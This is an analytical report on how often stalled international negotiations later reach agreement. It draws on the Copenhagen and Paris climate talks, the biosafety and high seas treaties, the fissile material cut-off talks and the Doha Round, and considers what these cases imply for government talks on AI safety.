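# Do stalled international negotiations later succeed? The historical record and what it implies for talks on AI safety

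## What counts as a stalled negotiation

A multilateral agreement is a written commitment among three or more governments. Many negotiations meant to produce one end without it, and what happens afterwards varies. The 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen closed without the binding treaty that many governments had wanted, but governments adopted one in Paris six years later. The Doha round of trade talks began in 2001 and has never reached the overall agreement it was meant to produce, although openDemocracy's *Gridlock* counts eight successful rounds before it.

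Observers at the time could not easily tell the two apart. When the University of Cambridge announced a 2010 book on deadlocks, it cited both the collapse of Doha and the "ongoing impasse over climate change" as examples. The question is how often stalled talks later succeed, and whether anything visible at the time of the stall distinguishes the ones that do.

The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have discussed its safety in multilateral talks and in talks between the United States and China, and neither has yet produced a binding agreement that both countries have joined. Patience with the existing forums makes sense if stalled talks usually recover. Otherwise, governments that want limits on AI have reason to look for other routes while the technology advances.

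### How governments make an agreement

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties, and its own history illustrates the steps involved. It began with a mandate, or formal decision to negotiate, when the UN General Assembly called a conference through resolutions in December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates also need a draft to work from, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had spent years preparing one. The delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969 by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980, more than ten years later.

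Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state to it. Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many forums choose another rule, usually consensus, which lets any participating state block a decision by objecting. States that dislike the text can still let it pass by staying silent.

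States next sign the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature that is subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound only when it ratifies, usually after its legislature or another domestic body has approved. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. Most multilateral treaties specify how many, and some also require ratification by particular states.

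Talks can go wrong at any of these points. Governments may never agree on a mandate. They may reach the concluding session with rival drafts and run out of time, or one objection may block a nearly finished text. After adoption, a legislature may refuse to approve the treaty, or too few governments may take the steps needed to bring it into force. A companion convention of 1986, which extends the treaty rules to international organizations, had not entered into force by 1999, when the United Nations published its guide.

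A blocking state is a government whose refusal prevents an agreement from being adopted, or whose absence would make it ineffective. Under a consensus rule, even the smallest participant can block adoption. A two-thirds vote can adopt a text over the objections of a few governments, but it cannot make them ratify it, and a treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, may achieve very little if the main nuclear powers stay out.

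### Four things people call failure

A negotiation counts as stalled if it has a formal mandate but reaches the end of its concluding session, or its deadline, without adopting the intended agreement. The mildest stall is a missed deadline, where the session ends with the text unfinished and the delegates agree to meet again. In a collapse, they make no such plan, or a government whose participation is necessary walks out and the rest give up. It can be hard to tell on the day which has happened, because governments sometimes walk out as a bargaining move and delegates sometimes promise to meet again only out of courtesy.

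A deadlock is a lasting stall in which no party makes a concession that would allow agreement, so identifying one takes time. Nobody could have known in the week after the Copenhagen summit whether the climate talks were deadlocked.

An agreement that governments adopt but never ratify differs from a stalled negotiation, because the negotiators finished their work. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have set up an international trade organization, with rules on competition among firms. The US Congress rejected the charter, so the competition rules never took effect (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007, *International Nonregimes*). The obstacle was domestic politics, which another negotiating session might not have removed.

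Finally, some talks are about whether to negotiate at all. Competition policy is again an example. Trade ministers named it in 1996 and 2001 as a subject for coming negotiations, and several international bodies set up working groups, but governments kept putting the negotiation off. Dimitrov and colleagues sort policy areas without a treaty into those where nobody has seriously tried to reach one, those where efforts have reached a stalemate, and those where governments have abandoned the effort. They count preliminary talks as effort, so they put competition policy among the stalemates. It is not a stall by the definition above, because talks without a mandate have no deadline to miss.

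This report counts only negotiations that had a mandate, because the number of subjects on which governments have no treaty is practically unlimited. Dimitrov and colleagues note that these subjects include street litter and noise pollution. They consider only cases in which states could have gained from an agreement, which is sensible but requires a judgement about every case. A mandate is easier to check, and it shows that governments took the prospect of an agreement seriously enough to commit themselves to trying. However, requiring a mandate excludes subjects so contentious that talks never formally began.

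### Whether there is a deal to be had

Some stalled talks have a possible agreement that both sides would prefer to no agreement, and some do not. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates the difference in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states have $100 to divide, and either can go to war instead of agreeing. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so its expected value to each is 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30. This is each state's outside option, or what it can get without an agreement. Neither state should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30 than they would by fighting.

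Those splits make up the bargaining range, which is the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to having no deal. In this example the range is $40 wide, which is the $100 at stake minus the two outside options of $30 each. If an agreement is worth V in total and the outside options are worth a and b, a range exists only when a + b is less than V.

Now suppose the states have better alternatives than war. One can get $60 by acting alone, and the other can get $50 by joining a different pact. Together they would need $110, but they have only $100 to divide, so every split leaves at least one of them worse off than with no deal. Better diplomacy will not help unless it changes what the states have to divide or what they could get elsewhere.

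In an intermediate case, a bargaining range exists but the parties cannot see it. If each state in the war example believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each values war at $55, and the two again want $110 between them. They cannot both be right, and whatever the true odds, their outside options add up to only $60. Fearon thinks such ranges are normal, since most disputes have many dimensions and governments can link one issue to another or simply pay. He grants that domestic politics often rules such bargains out. Nobody suggested that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War.

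Even when both states can see a range of agreements they would prefer to war, they may not agree quickly, because they still have to choose a point within it. A 35–65 split and a 65–35 split might both be better than war, but each state prefers the one that gives it the larger share. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes governments holding out in the hope that the other side will concede first. Neither knows the least the other would accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own minimum. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more they gain by holding out for a larger share, so agreements that are expected to last may take longer to reach.

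The parties must also expect the deal to hold. When verification is weak, they are less able to check that the others comply, so each values the agreement less. This can leave no terms that every party prefers to having no deal, even if stronger verification would make such terms possible.

A stall can therefore occur whether the range of deals both sides would accept is wide, hidden or empty. Research on negotiations between individuals gives some idea of how often the parties want an impasse. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, asked people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without agreement. In 44 percent of cases neither side had wanted that outcome, in 39 percent one side had, and in 17 percent both had. These are people's own recollections, and governments may behave differently, but it would be surprising if every diplomatic stall were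 unintended. Andrew Gamble argues in *The politics of deadlocks* (2010) that refusing to agree can be rational for a political party to a dispute whose alternative is better than the offer.

### Why research favoured the successes

Scholars have complained for decades that few studies examine failed talks. *Deadlocks in International Negotiations* (1994), a study of five deadlocks at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, noted that negotiation theorists had paid the subject little attention. Two edited volumes later tried to fill the gap. Amrita Narlikar's introduction to *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations* (2010) described a rich literature on how to negotiate well but very few works on deadlock. Guy Olivier Faure likewise observed in *Unfinished Business* (2012) that most studies are about successful talks.

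The two books define their subject differently. Faure defines failure as a set of sessions that governments or other parties convened to reach an agreement and that "broke up in continued disagreement". This is a datable event, close to a stall. Narlikar calls deadlocks "the still points of all negotiation", and Gamble's chapter in the same volume describes a position in which it is impossible to proceed or act, a condition that can last for years. Faure also goes beyond his own definition. In a closing chapter, *Failures Lessons for Theory*, Faure (2012) counts the Munich agreement of 1938 as unfinished business because the parties did not respect it. Breaking a treaty is a failure of some kind, but it provides little evidence about whether stalled talks recover.

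Stalled negotiations are probably neglected in part because they leave fewer records. A treaty has a text, a date and a list of parties, while an abandoned negotiation may leave only drafts. Teaching seems to have contributed too, at least in business schools. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched more than 175 standard negotiation exercises, which researchers also use as experiments, and found 3,055 words indicating agreement and 232 indicating an impasse. In thirteen reviews of the negotiation literature, only 27 of 2,207 references dealt directly with impasses.

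As a result, research on international regimes has "no control groups", as Dimitrov and colleagues put it. Their example is networks of experts, which many scholars consider critical to making environmental treaties. Such networks have also been active on the issue of coral reefs, where no treaty exists. Someone who looked only at successful negotiations would find experts every time and could easily overrate their importance.

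Working backwards from a success to earlier failures invites the same mistake, because it leaves out the stalled talks that led nowhere. Someone who starts from the Paris Agreement, for example, will find Copenhagen and may conclude that its failure prepared the success. A collection made up only of failures doesn't solve the problem either. Faure's case studies, which run from the London Conference of 1830–33 on Belgium to the siege at Waco, can show why talks break down but not how often they recover. Measuring that requires a list of stalls compiled without regard to how they ended.

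### Reference classes, base rates and open cases

Forecasters use such a list as a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to provide a starting point. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. In a hypothetical class of twenty stalled multilateral negotiations, eight of which later reached agreement, the base rate of agreement is 40 percent. A forecaster would start by giving a newly stalled negotiation a 40 percent chance of reaching agreement, then adjust up or down for its particular circumstances.

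Choosing which stalled talks to count is the difficult part. Counting all of them since 1945 gives a fairly large sample, but it combines talks on subjects as different as fisheries and nuclear weapons. Stalled arms talks between rival powers may be more similar to talks on AI safety, but there are so few of them that one or two different outcomes would change the success rate considerably.

The outcome counted here is a successor agreement, which is a later agreement on the main question of the stalled talks. It may be full, partial or without the main powers. For the same set of talks, counting all three kinds gives a higher base rate than counting only full agreements. A stall is a productive failure only if it helped bring about the later agreement, and counting agreements cannot show whether it did.

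Some of the cases will still be open, meaning that their outcome is not yet known. Statisticians call these censored observations. Suppose that five of the twelve invented negotiations without agreement are still going on. Counting them as failures gives the 40 percent above, which is too low if any of them eventually succeeds. Leaving them out gives eight out of fifteen, or 53 percent, which is probably too high because talks that drag on tend to be the difficult ones.

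A better method is to count the years each negotiation spent stalled, up to its agreement, its abandonment or the present day. If the twenty negotiations were stalled for a combined 160 years and eight ended in agreement, a stalled negotiation has a chance of 8 in 160, or 5 percent, of reaching agreement in the coming year. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Open cases contribute the years they have been stalled so far, so nobody has to guess how they will end. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, a stalled negotiation would have about a 10 percent chance of agreement within two years and about 40 percent within ten. The rate may well fall over time, since the easier cases tend to settle early and leave the harder ones behind.

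## The view that failed rounds prepare later agreements

Some scholars and negotiators think a stall can make a later agreement more likely, and their main example is the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. During the Paris talks, the political scientist Joshua Busby wrote in *People think that the Copenhagen climate talks failed* (Good Authority, 2015) that if Paris succeeded, it would be largely because of Copenhagen. Milkoreit (2019) went further in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, writing that Paris could not have succeeded without the earlier failure. Kaveh Guilanpour, a British delegate at Copenhagen, told Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone (2023) for their Harvard teaching case, *Bad COP and Not Much “Hopenhagen”*, that he remembered the summit as a disaster, but one that "triggered a dynamic that ended up in the Paris Agreement".

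These are all claims of productive failure, and the history of the climate talks supports them only in part.

### Why the Copenhagen talks stalled

Governments wanted the summit to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that committed industrialized countries to cut emissions to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. China and India had no targets under it, and the United States never ratified it. In December 2007, governments meeting in Bali agreed to finish negotiating in Copenhagen two years later.

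The negotiators arrived with a draft of nearly 200 pages and thousands of square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Most developing countries wanted binding emissions cuts for rich countries again, but not for themselves. The US Senate had unanimously opposed that arrangement in 1997. As Milkoreit explains, President Obama therefore sought an agreement that the United States could join without a Senate vote, which ruled out new legal obligations to cut emissions. There was probably no treaty on the Kyoto model that both the United States and China would have accepted.

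The Danish hosts made things worse. Early in the conference the *Guardian* published a compromise text that they had drafted privately with a small group of countries, and many developing countries concluded that the hosts were working for the other side. Delegates then lost a day of the second week arguing over which texts they could use, according to the *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. On the last evening Obama settled a three-page text, the Copenhagen Accord, with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, and announced it to the press before most delegates had seen it.

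The closing session lasted nearly 13 hours. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua led the objections, and a Venezuelan delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged her country's metal nameplate on the table until her hand bled. All the developed countries and most developing ones, including those speaking for the African and small-island groups, wanted to adopt the Accord. The consensus rule allowed a few objectors to block adoption, so the conference only "took note" of it.

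### What survived from the Accord

The Accord invited both developed and developing countries to submit, by 31 January 2010, their own plans for limiting emissions. According to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by the American climate policy institute C2ES, the Accord also set an aspirational limit of 2°C on warming and promised money to developing countries. It contained no binding cuts and no date for global emissions to peak. The United States and China had argued about outside checks on developing countries and compromised on "international consultations and analysis", a phrase nobody had yet defined.

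A year later, in Cancún, governments formally adopted most of these terms. They still disagreed about whether the Kyoto targets should continue, so they listed the national pledges in separate documents and referred to those in the formal decisions, according to C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun*. Third World Network, which follows the talks from the viewpoint of developing countries, reports Bolivia's objection that this would allow voluntary pledges to replace fixed targets. The talks did later move in that direction.

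In Durban in December 2011, governments adopted a new mandate to negotiate an agreement by 2015 that would have legal force and apply to every country. Unlike the mandate for the Kyoto talks, it did not exempt developing countries from new commitments, but it left open what form the commitments would take. C2ES (2012) observed that negotiators had two models: binding targets that countries negotiate with one another, and voluntary actions that each country defines for itself. In Warsaw in 2013, negotiators moved towards the second by inviting every country to prepare a "nationally determined" contribution.

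In *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (2016), the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky traces many of the Paris terms, paragraph by paragraph, back through these decisions to the Accord. The main terms developed as follows, with the Paris figures for finance taken from the decision that accompanied the agreement.

| Subject | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
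| Limit on warming | 2°C, with a later look at 1.5°C | 2°C as a formal goal | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C |
| National action | Voluntary pledges, due January 2010 | The same pledges, in lists that the decisions cite | A new plan from every country every five years |
| Checking | "Consultations and analysis" for developing countries | Separate rules for developed and developing countries | One system, with flexibility for countries that lack capacity |
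| Finance | $30 billion for 2010–2012, and $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same sums | $100 billion a year until 2025, then a new goal at least as high |

National pledges changed what governments had to agree on. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they bargained over each rich country's emissions target, and a country that disliked its target could leave. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. It must submit a plan and report on progress, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. Falkner (2016) credits the agreement with accepting that nobody can force the major powers into drastic cuts.

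Governments reached agreement in Paris partly by asking less of one another than many of them had wanted in Copenhagen, which made the result weaker. Bodansky cites an estimate from the research group Climate Action Tracker that the world would have been heading for 2.4 to 2.7°C of warming even if every country had carried out its first plan in full.

### How a failure might help

Failed talks can give governments a better idea of what the others will accept. This matters when there is a deal that all of them would accept but they don't know it. Monheim (2015) interviewed 55 negotiators, officials and observers about Copenhagen and Cancún for *The management of multilateral negotiations*, which lists knowledge of each side's "red lines" among the benefits of an earlier failure.

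Dannecker and colleagues describe how this happened in one small meeting. As the summit fell apart, the British negotiator Pete Betts and the Australian Robert Owen-Jones gathered a few delegates from rich and developing countries and asked what each really needed. In the official sessions, several developing countries had insisted on reporting their emissions only every six years, while developed countries wanted reports every three. Asked why, delegates from developing countries said they lacked the money and technical capacity to measure more often, but they largely agreed that the system needed regular reports. The group could then discuss shorter intervals, with exemptions for small countries and help for those that needed it, which was further than two weeks of formal debate had got.

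The same group grew into a coalition, the Cartagena Dialogue, which brought together countries from both sides of the old divide. Many of its members had held similar positions before Copenhagen but had negotiated through blocs that disagreed. Monheim credits the Dialogue with helping to secure agreement in Cancún.

A failed round can also leave a draft that negotiators can use later. Negotiators told Monheim that in Cancún they built on the Copenhagen Accord. It is easier to amend a text that most governments have already accepted than to start again with 200 pages of disputed text in brackets.

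A failed round can also discredit the way the talks were run. In Copenhagen, more than 100 leaders arrived near the end expecting to sign something, and their negotiators had to spend the last days briefing them. The French hosts of the Paris talks instead invited almost 150 leaders to the opening and then left the negotiators to work, Energy Voice reported. Mexico, which chaired the Cancún talks, promised that there would be "no Mexican text".

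Busby goes further, arguing that Copenhagen discredited the whole idea of a treaty with negotiated targets. I'm less convinced, because Kyoto was already in trouble. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new targets for the period after 2012. They often complained that the protocol covered too little of the world's emissions without the United States and China, which had been true for years before the summit.

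Finally, a second public failure may do more damage than the first. Many of Monheim's interviewees said Copenhagen had endangered the UN forum itself. Smaller countries feared that the large ones would move the talks to meetings where smaller countries had no voice. Sterk, writing about Cancún, recalled the same worry and the relief when governments adopted the agreements.

This pressure works on states that need the forum. A small island state has few other ways to influence American or Chinese emissions, so it has good reason to compromise. A major power that can act alone or with a few partners has less to fear from another failure. In Copenhagen the major powers had already accepted the text, and the objections came mainly from smaller states. The governments under the most pressure were therefore roughly the ones that had objected, which may not be true in other stalled talks.

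### What the failure did not cause

The central idea of the Paris Agreement, voluntary national actions with international review, is older than the Copenhagen failure. The United States had proposed it before the summit, as Milkoreit shows, and kept proposing it afterwards because the Senate had not changed. Other governments came to respond differently, and much of that shift had to do with China.

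In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced plans to limit their emissions. Harvard Law School's *Architect of the breakthrough* describes the months of quiet negotiation behind the announcement, led on the American side by the climate envoy Todd Stern. The two largest emitters now publicly backed the same approach, which made it harder for others to hold out. The American effort to work with China began before the Copenhagen talks failed. The Obama administration had put China at the centre of its climate diplomacy when it took office in 2009, according to the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern*. The failure may still have shown American officials how much work they had to do.

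Conditions outside the talks were changing as well. Wind and solar power became much cheaper, which reduced the cost of making a pledge. Air pollution in China had become intolerable, and Busby thinks this made the Chinese government more constructive. None of these changes depended on the failure in Copenhagen. They make it harder to accept Milkoreit's statement that the failure was indispensable, and elsewhere in the same article Milkoreit gives the main credit to American domestic politics and cooperation with China.

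How much a failed round helps depends on what it is compared with. Copenhagen surely did more for a later agreement than two years without talks would have done. But if the last few objectors had given way that night, governments would have had the Accord's terms a year earlier and could still have negotiated a fuller agreement. Compared with that outcome, the failure added only what an adopted Accord would not have produced, such as more careful chairing and perhaps the Cartagena Dialogue. Those benefits have to be weighed against the delay. Monheim, in a post for the LSE, puts the cost of late action on climate change in the billions of dollars.

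### Two faster recoveries

The talks on a biosafety protocol to govern trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds and grain, recovered within a year. Governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the protocol and failed. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, all agricultural exporters, opposed terms that most other countries were ready to accept. A central dispute was whether exporters would need an importing government's consent before shipping bulk grain.

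Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, after each side made concessions. Exporters must obtain consent before the first shipment of modified organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seeds. Grain for food, animal feed or processing has a lighter procedure, in which governments post their approvals to a shared database and shipments carry papers stating that they "may contain" modified organisms. Negotiators also removed a clause that protected existing trade rights and put softer language in the preamble. The United States, one of the largest exporters, agreed to the text but has never joined the protocol.

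Talks on the high seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, reached agreement just over six months after they stalled. The fifth negotiating session was supposed to be the last, but the delegates ran out of time and suspended it on 26 August 2022. They resumed in February 2023, agreed on a text on 4 March and formally adopted it that June.

Money was one of the hardest issues. Companies may profit from the genetic material of deep-sea organisms, and developing countries wanted a share. Under the final text, developed countries pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone has proved a profit. Each pays an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. Governments also agreed that a three-quarters majority can create a protected area if they cannot reach consensus.

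In both cases the negotiators kept their draft and changed a few terms that had blocked it. The high seas talks barely failed, since the delegates suspended the session so that they could continue it later. These recoveries are good evidence that a missed deadline need not matter much, but weaker evidence about talks that have been stuck for ten years.

### Whether the chair makes the difference

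Monheim offers another explanation for the contrast between Copenhagen and Cancún, which is that the talks were chaired very differently. The interests and relative power of the main countries hardly changed in the year between them, so they cannot account for the contrast. All the interviewees said the Copenhagen process lacked transparency, and 97 percent called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 percent called the process transparent and 87 percent called it inclusive.

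The details are persuasive. The Danish climate ministry and the prime minister's office were feuding, and the climate minister's chief adviser resigned weeks before the summit. When the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as chair, he called for a vote that the procedure did not allow and admitted to the delegates that he did not know "your rules". Mexico settled the rivalry between its own ministries early and chose its foreign minister, the experienced diplomat Patricia Espinosa, as chair. She held open consultations throughout the year, and 95 percent of interviewees supported her. On the last night only Bolivia objected, and Espinosa declared a consensus anyway. One lead negotiator disliked parts of the text but accepted it because of her authority.

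There are reasons to discount this somewhat. The interviewees knew how each summit had ended, and people tend to think better of a chair who succeeded. Monheim also founded a centre that trains host governments to run negotiations, as the LSE post discloses, and so has a professional interest in the conclusion.

Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, raises a more serious problem in Global Policy's *Book Review* (2015). The Danes and the Mexicans used many of the same techniques, but delegates trusted only the Mexicans. Cancún also had fewer delegates, fewer heads of government and much lower expectations. Above all, its main achievement was to ratify what leaders had worked out in Copenhagen, which, she writes, "secured the political breakthrough". She thinks Monheim underrates how much a failed round helps the next one. Nobody can know whether Espinosa would have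 succeeded in the earlier round, although she might have led it if Denmark and Mexico had not swapped turns as host.

The two explanations overlap. Later hosts took far more care to be open because they had seen what happened to the Danes, so better chairing was partly a result of the failure. In *Negotiating the Paris Agreement* (2021), a collection of participants' accounts, Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues find it "highly implausible" that governments would have agreed in 2015 without a chair who mediated between them. They also credit an early understanding that the deal would cover all countries and have some legal force, while letting each decide its own contribution. Monheim is one of the editors, so this is not independent support, but the contributors include negotiators from China, the United States and Africa who had little reason to flatter the French.

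### Stories chosen with hindsight

One objection to this view is that people cite only failures that came before a success. Monheim's book compares three pairs of meetings, and in each pair the second succeeded where the first had failed. Depledge adds a fourth, the climate talks that broke down in The Hague in 2000 and recovered in Bonn in 2001. Because all four recovered, they can't be used to estimate how often stalled talks recover.

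One of the pairs also looks different now. Trade ministers failed to launch a new round of talks in Seattle in 1999 and succeeded in Doha in 2001, but the Doha round stalled and never reached its overall agreement. Seattle would have looked like a productive failure in 2001, when the success that followed it was only an agreement to negotiate.

Memories are no more reliable. Guilanpour judged Copenhagen more kindly after Paris, and might not have done so if Paris had failed. Records from the time are more useful. In December 2009 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many people saw the Accord as an outline of a future framework, though it also reported widespread disappointment and did not predict a treaty. So the hopeful reading was one of several that existed before anyone knew the outcome.

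Defenders of productive failure can reply that researchers can check the documents without relying on anyone's memory. They can compare a rejected text with the later agreement to see which terms reappear, and the comparison could easily have counted against the defenders' view. In Copenhagen, Brazil, South Africa, India and China circulated a draft that would have bound developed countries to a collective cut of 40 percent by 2020. Neither the Cancún Agreements nor the Paris Agreement includes that target, but both include the Accord's pledges, finance goal and temperature limit.

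I think this reply shows that the work done in Copenhagen mattered. It is much weaker evidence that the failure mattered, because the same terms would presumably have survived if the conference had adopted them. Showing that the failure mattered would require evidence that governments later accepted something they would have refused if the first round had gone smoothly. The small-room meeting in Copenhagen comes closest to such evidence, since the participants met because the official talks were collapsing.

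The documents are also useful for forecasting because they are available before the outcome is known. By early 2010 an observer could see that the largest emitters had accepted a common text and that only a handful of smaller states openly opposed it. Within a year of the summit, 140 countries had declared their support for the Copenhagen Accord. There is much less reason for optimism when talks stall without a text acceptable to the main powers.

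## The view that deadlocks reflect lasting conflicts of interest

Some scholars think many talks stall because no text would satisfy every government whose agreement is needed, and that a better chair or another session would not change this.

This explanation is most convincing for talks that have been stuck for a long time. Governments employ professional negotiators and try different chairs, drafts and leaders over the years, so someone would probably have found an acceptable deal if one existed. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that an acceptable deal exists, and that if one does, the parties have a 15 percent chance of reaching agreement each year. After one year without agreement, the observer should still put the chance that such a deal exists at 46 percent. After ten years, it should be about 16 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate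 why a decade of failure is much stronger evidence of a lasting conflict of interest than one missed deadline.

Delay also helps show whether a government is able to concede more. In trade talks, every delegation says that its parliament will not accept further concessions, and the others cannot easily tell whether this is true. Parízek (2016), in *Communication and Credibility in Multilateral Negotiations*, points out that a government can prove it by accepting the losses that delay causes. A government that still refuses to concede more as those losses grow probably cannot do so.

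Governments with good alternatives to a deal can wait, as Paul Poast has found in talks on military alliances. In trade, the alternative to a global deal is a bilateral or regional one. In *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations*, the journalist Paul Blustein counted more than 400 such agreements in force in late 2008 and warned that governments increasingly saw them as reasonable substitutes.

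### Why agreement may be getting harder

Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young argue in *Gridlock* (2013) that deadlock has become more common because earlier cooperation succeeded. After 1945, international institutions helped keep the peace between the great powers and open up trade. Countries grew richer and more dependent on one another, which created new problems and gave more governments the power to obstruct solutions. Hale, Held and Young name four causes of deadlock in their summary for openDemocracy.

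One reason agreement has become harder is that more powers have a say. The United States could largely write the rules of the post-war economy after consulting Britain and a few other allies. By the financial crisis of 2008, the established powers needed the G20, a group that includes China, India and Brazil. If each necessary government has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a draft, all of them will accept it 33 percent of the time if there are five and 11 percent of the time if there are ten. Real governments influence one another, so the decline is probably less steep.

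Institutions are also slow to change. Their founders gave special privileges to the powers of the day, such as permanent seats on the UN Security Council, to make sure they joined. Rising powers now object to these privileges, and few institutions have a way to adjust to shifts in power.

The problems have become harder. Trade negotiators once dealt mainly with tariffs on manufactured goods. They now also discuss patents, food safety and labour standards. These issues affect domestic law, and countries often disagree sharply about them. Finally, the authors blame fragmentation. The world had 37 intergovernmental organizations in 1909 and more than 7,600 institutions and offshoots in 2011, many with overlapping mandates and all competing for money and attention.

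Not all of these causes imply an empty bargaining range. Each additional party whose consent is needed brings its own minimum demand, so a larger number of powers can eliminate the range. Fragmentation and slow institutions may only make a possible deal harder to reach, and governments can sometimes fix that, as they did when they moved economic talks from the G7 to the G20. *Gridlock* therefore explains deadlock partly by conflicting interests and partly by institutions that work badly.

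### Deals that help a rival more

Realists, who see international politics as a contest for power and security, add that governments compare their own gains with those of their rivals, because a rival that gains more from a deal today may be more dangerous later. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as U = V − k(W − V), where U is what a deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap between the two.

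In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and each would get $30 without a deal. If neither cares how much the other gains (k = 0), the range of splits both would accept is $40 wide. If k is 1, each state subtracts from its own gain the amount by which its rival's gain exceeds it. A state offered $40 would gain $10 while its rival gained $30, so it would value the deal at 10 − (30 − 10) = −$10 and refuse. Each state now holds out for at least $43.33, and the range shrinks to about $13.

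An equal division of the gains remains acceptable however large k becomes, so concern about relative gains rules out every possible deal only when the parties cannot adjust who gains what. They can usually adjust a payment, but a ban on making a weapons material is harder to adjust because it preserves whatever lead one side already has.

### The fissile material talks

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a verifiable treaty to ban the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus, was given the job of negotiating it. In March 1995 the Conference accepted a mandate drawn up by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon and set up a committee to negotiate the treaty by the end of that year's session, according to the Arms Control Association's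 *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*. The committee never started work.

UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, says the main dispute in Shannon's consultations was whether the treaty should cover existing stocks as well as future production. Shannon's mandate left this open by allowing any delegation to raise it once talks began. The wording won agreement to negotiate but only postponed the dispute.

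Several governments have since held up the talks, for different reasons. *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, gives roughly the following chronology.

| Period | Main governments holding out | Objection or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2003 | China and Russia | Wanted parallel talks on an arms race in space |
| 2004 to early 2009 | United States | Said that nobody could verify a ban effectively |
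| 2007 | China, Iran and Pakistan | Withheld support from a package that nearly achieved consensus |
| Since May 2009 | Pakistan | Wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks |

The talks came closest to starting in 2009. President Obama dropped the American objection in April, and on 29 May the Conference adopted its first programme of work in ten years, which included a group to negotiate the ban. Pakistan then objected to the arrangements for carrying out the programme, and the group never met.

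Pakistan's argument closely matches the realist argument. India has a larger stockpile, and Pakistan told the Conference in 2013 that a ban on new production alone would "lock in the advantage of those with the larger stockpiles". Including existing stocks would change who gains, but the United States has insisted that the treaty cover only new production. The United States, Britain, France and Russia have all declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and most observers believe that China has stopped too. These five states would give up little under a production ban. The burden would fall on India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which all still make weapons material, according to the Arms Control Association.

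Pakistan may not be the only government with objections to the treaty. In October 2010 the General Assembly voted 179 to 1, with 2 abstentions, to urge the Conference to start negotiating, and Pakistan cast the only vote against. But Pakistan had voted for a similar resolution in 2004, when the United States was holding up the talks. A government risks little by supporting a treaty that another government is blocking, and this may have been true of some of the 179. India, for example, joined Pakistan in 2015 in criticizing a draft by government experts because it left out past production. Dawn reported that Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the UN in 2012 that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament either.

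The objectors have changed over time, which complicates the idea of a lasting conflict of interest. China, Russia and the United States each gave up a position that had once seemed firm. The consensus rule remained, and under it some government always had an objection and the power to block talks. In 2022 the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Twelve governments formed a group in 2024 to promote the treaty, and Pakistan held the last presidency of the Conference's 2026 session, but formal negotiations have still not begun after 31 years.

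### The Doha Round

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) launched the Doha Round in November 2001 as a "single undertaking", meaning that no part of the deal was final until every part was agreed. In principle this helps governments reach a deal, because one that loses on farm tariffs can gain on services. But a dispute over one subject can also hold up all the others.

The first breakdown came in Cancún in September 2003. The European Union and others wanted negotiations on the four "Singapore issues": investment, competition, government procurement and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Many developing countries refused. Fergusson (2003), in *The WTO Cancún Ministerial*, calls this the immediate cause of the collapse, but notes that agriculture and access to industrial markets were also in dispute.

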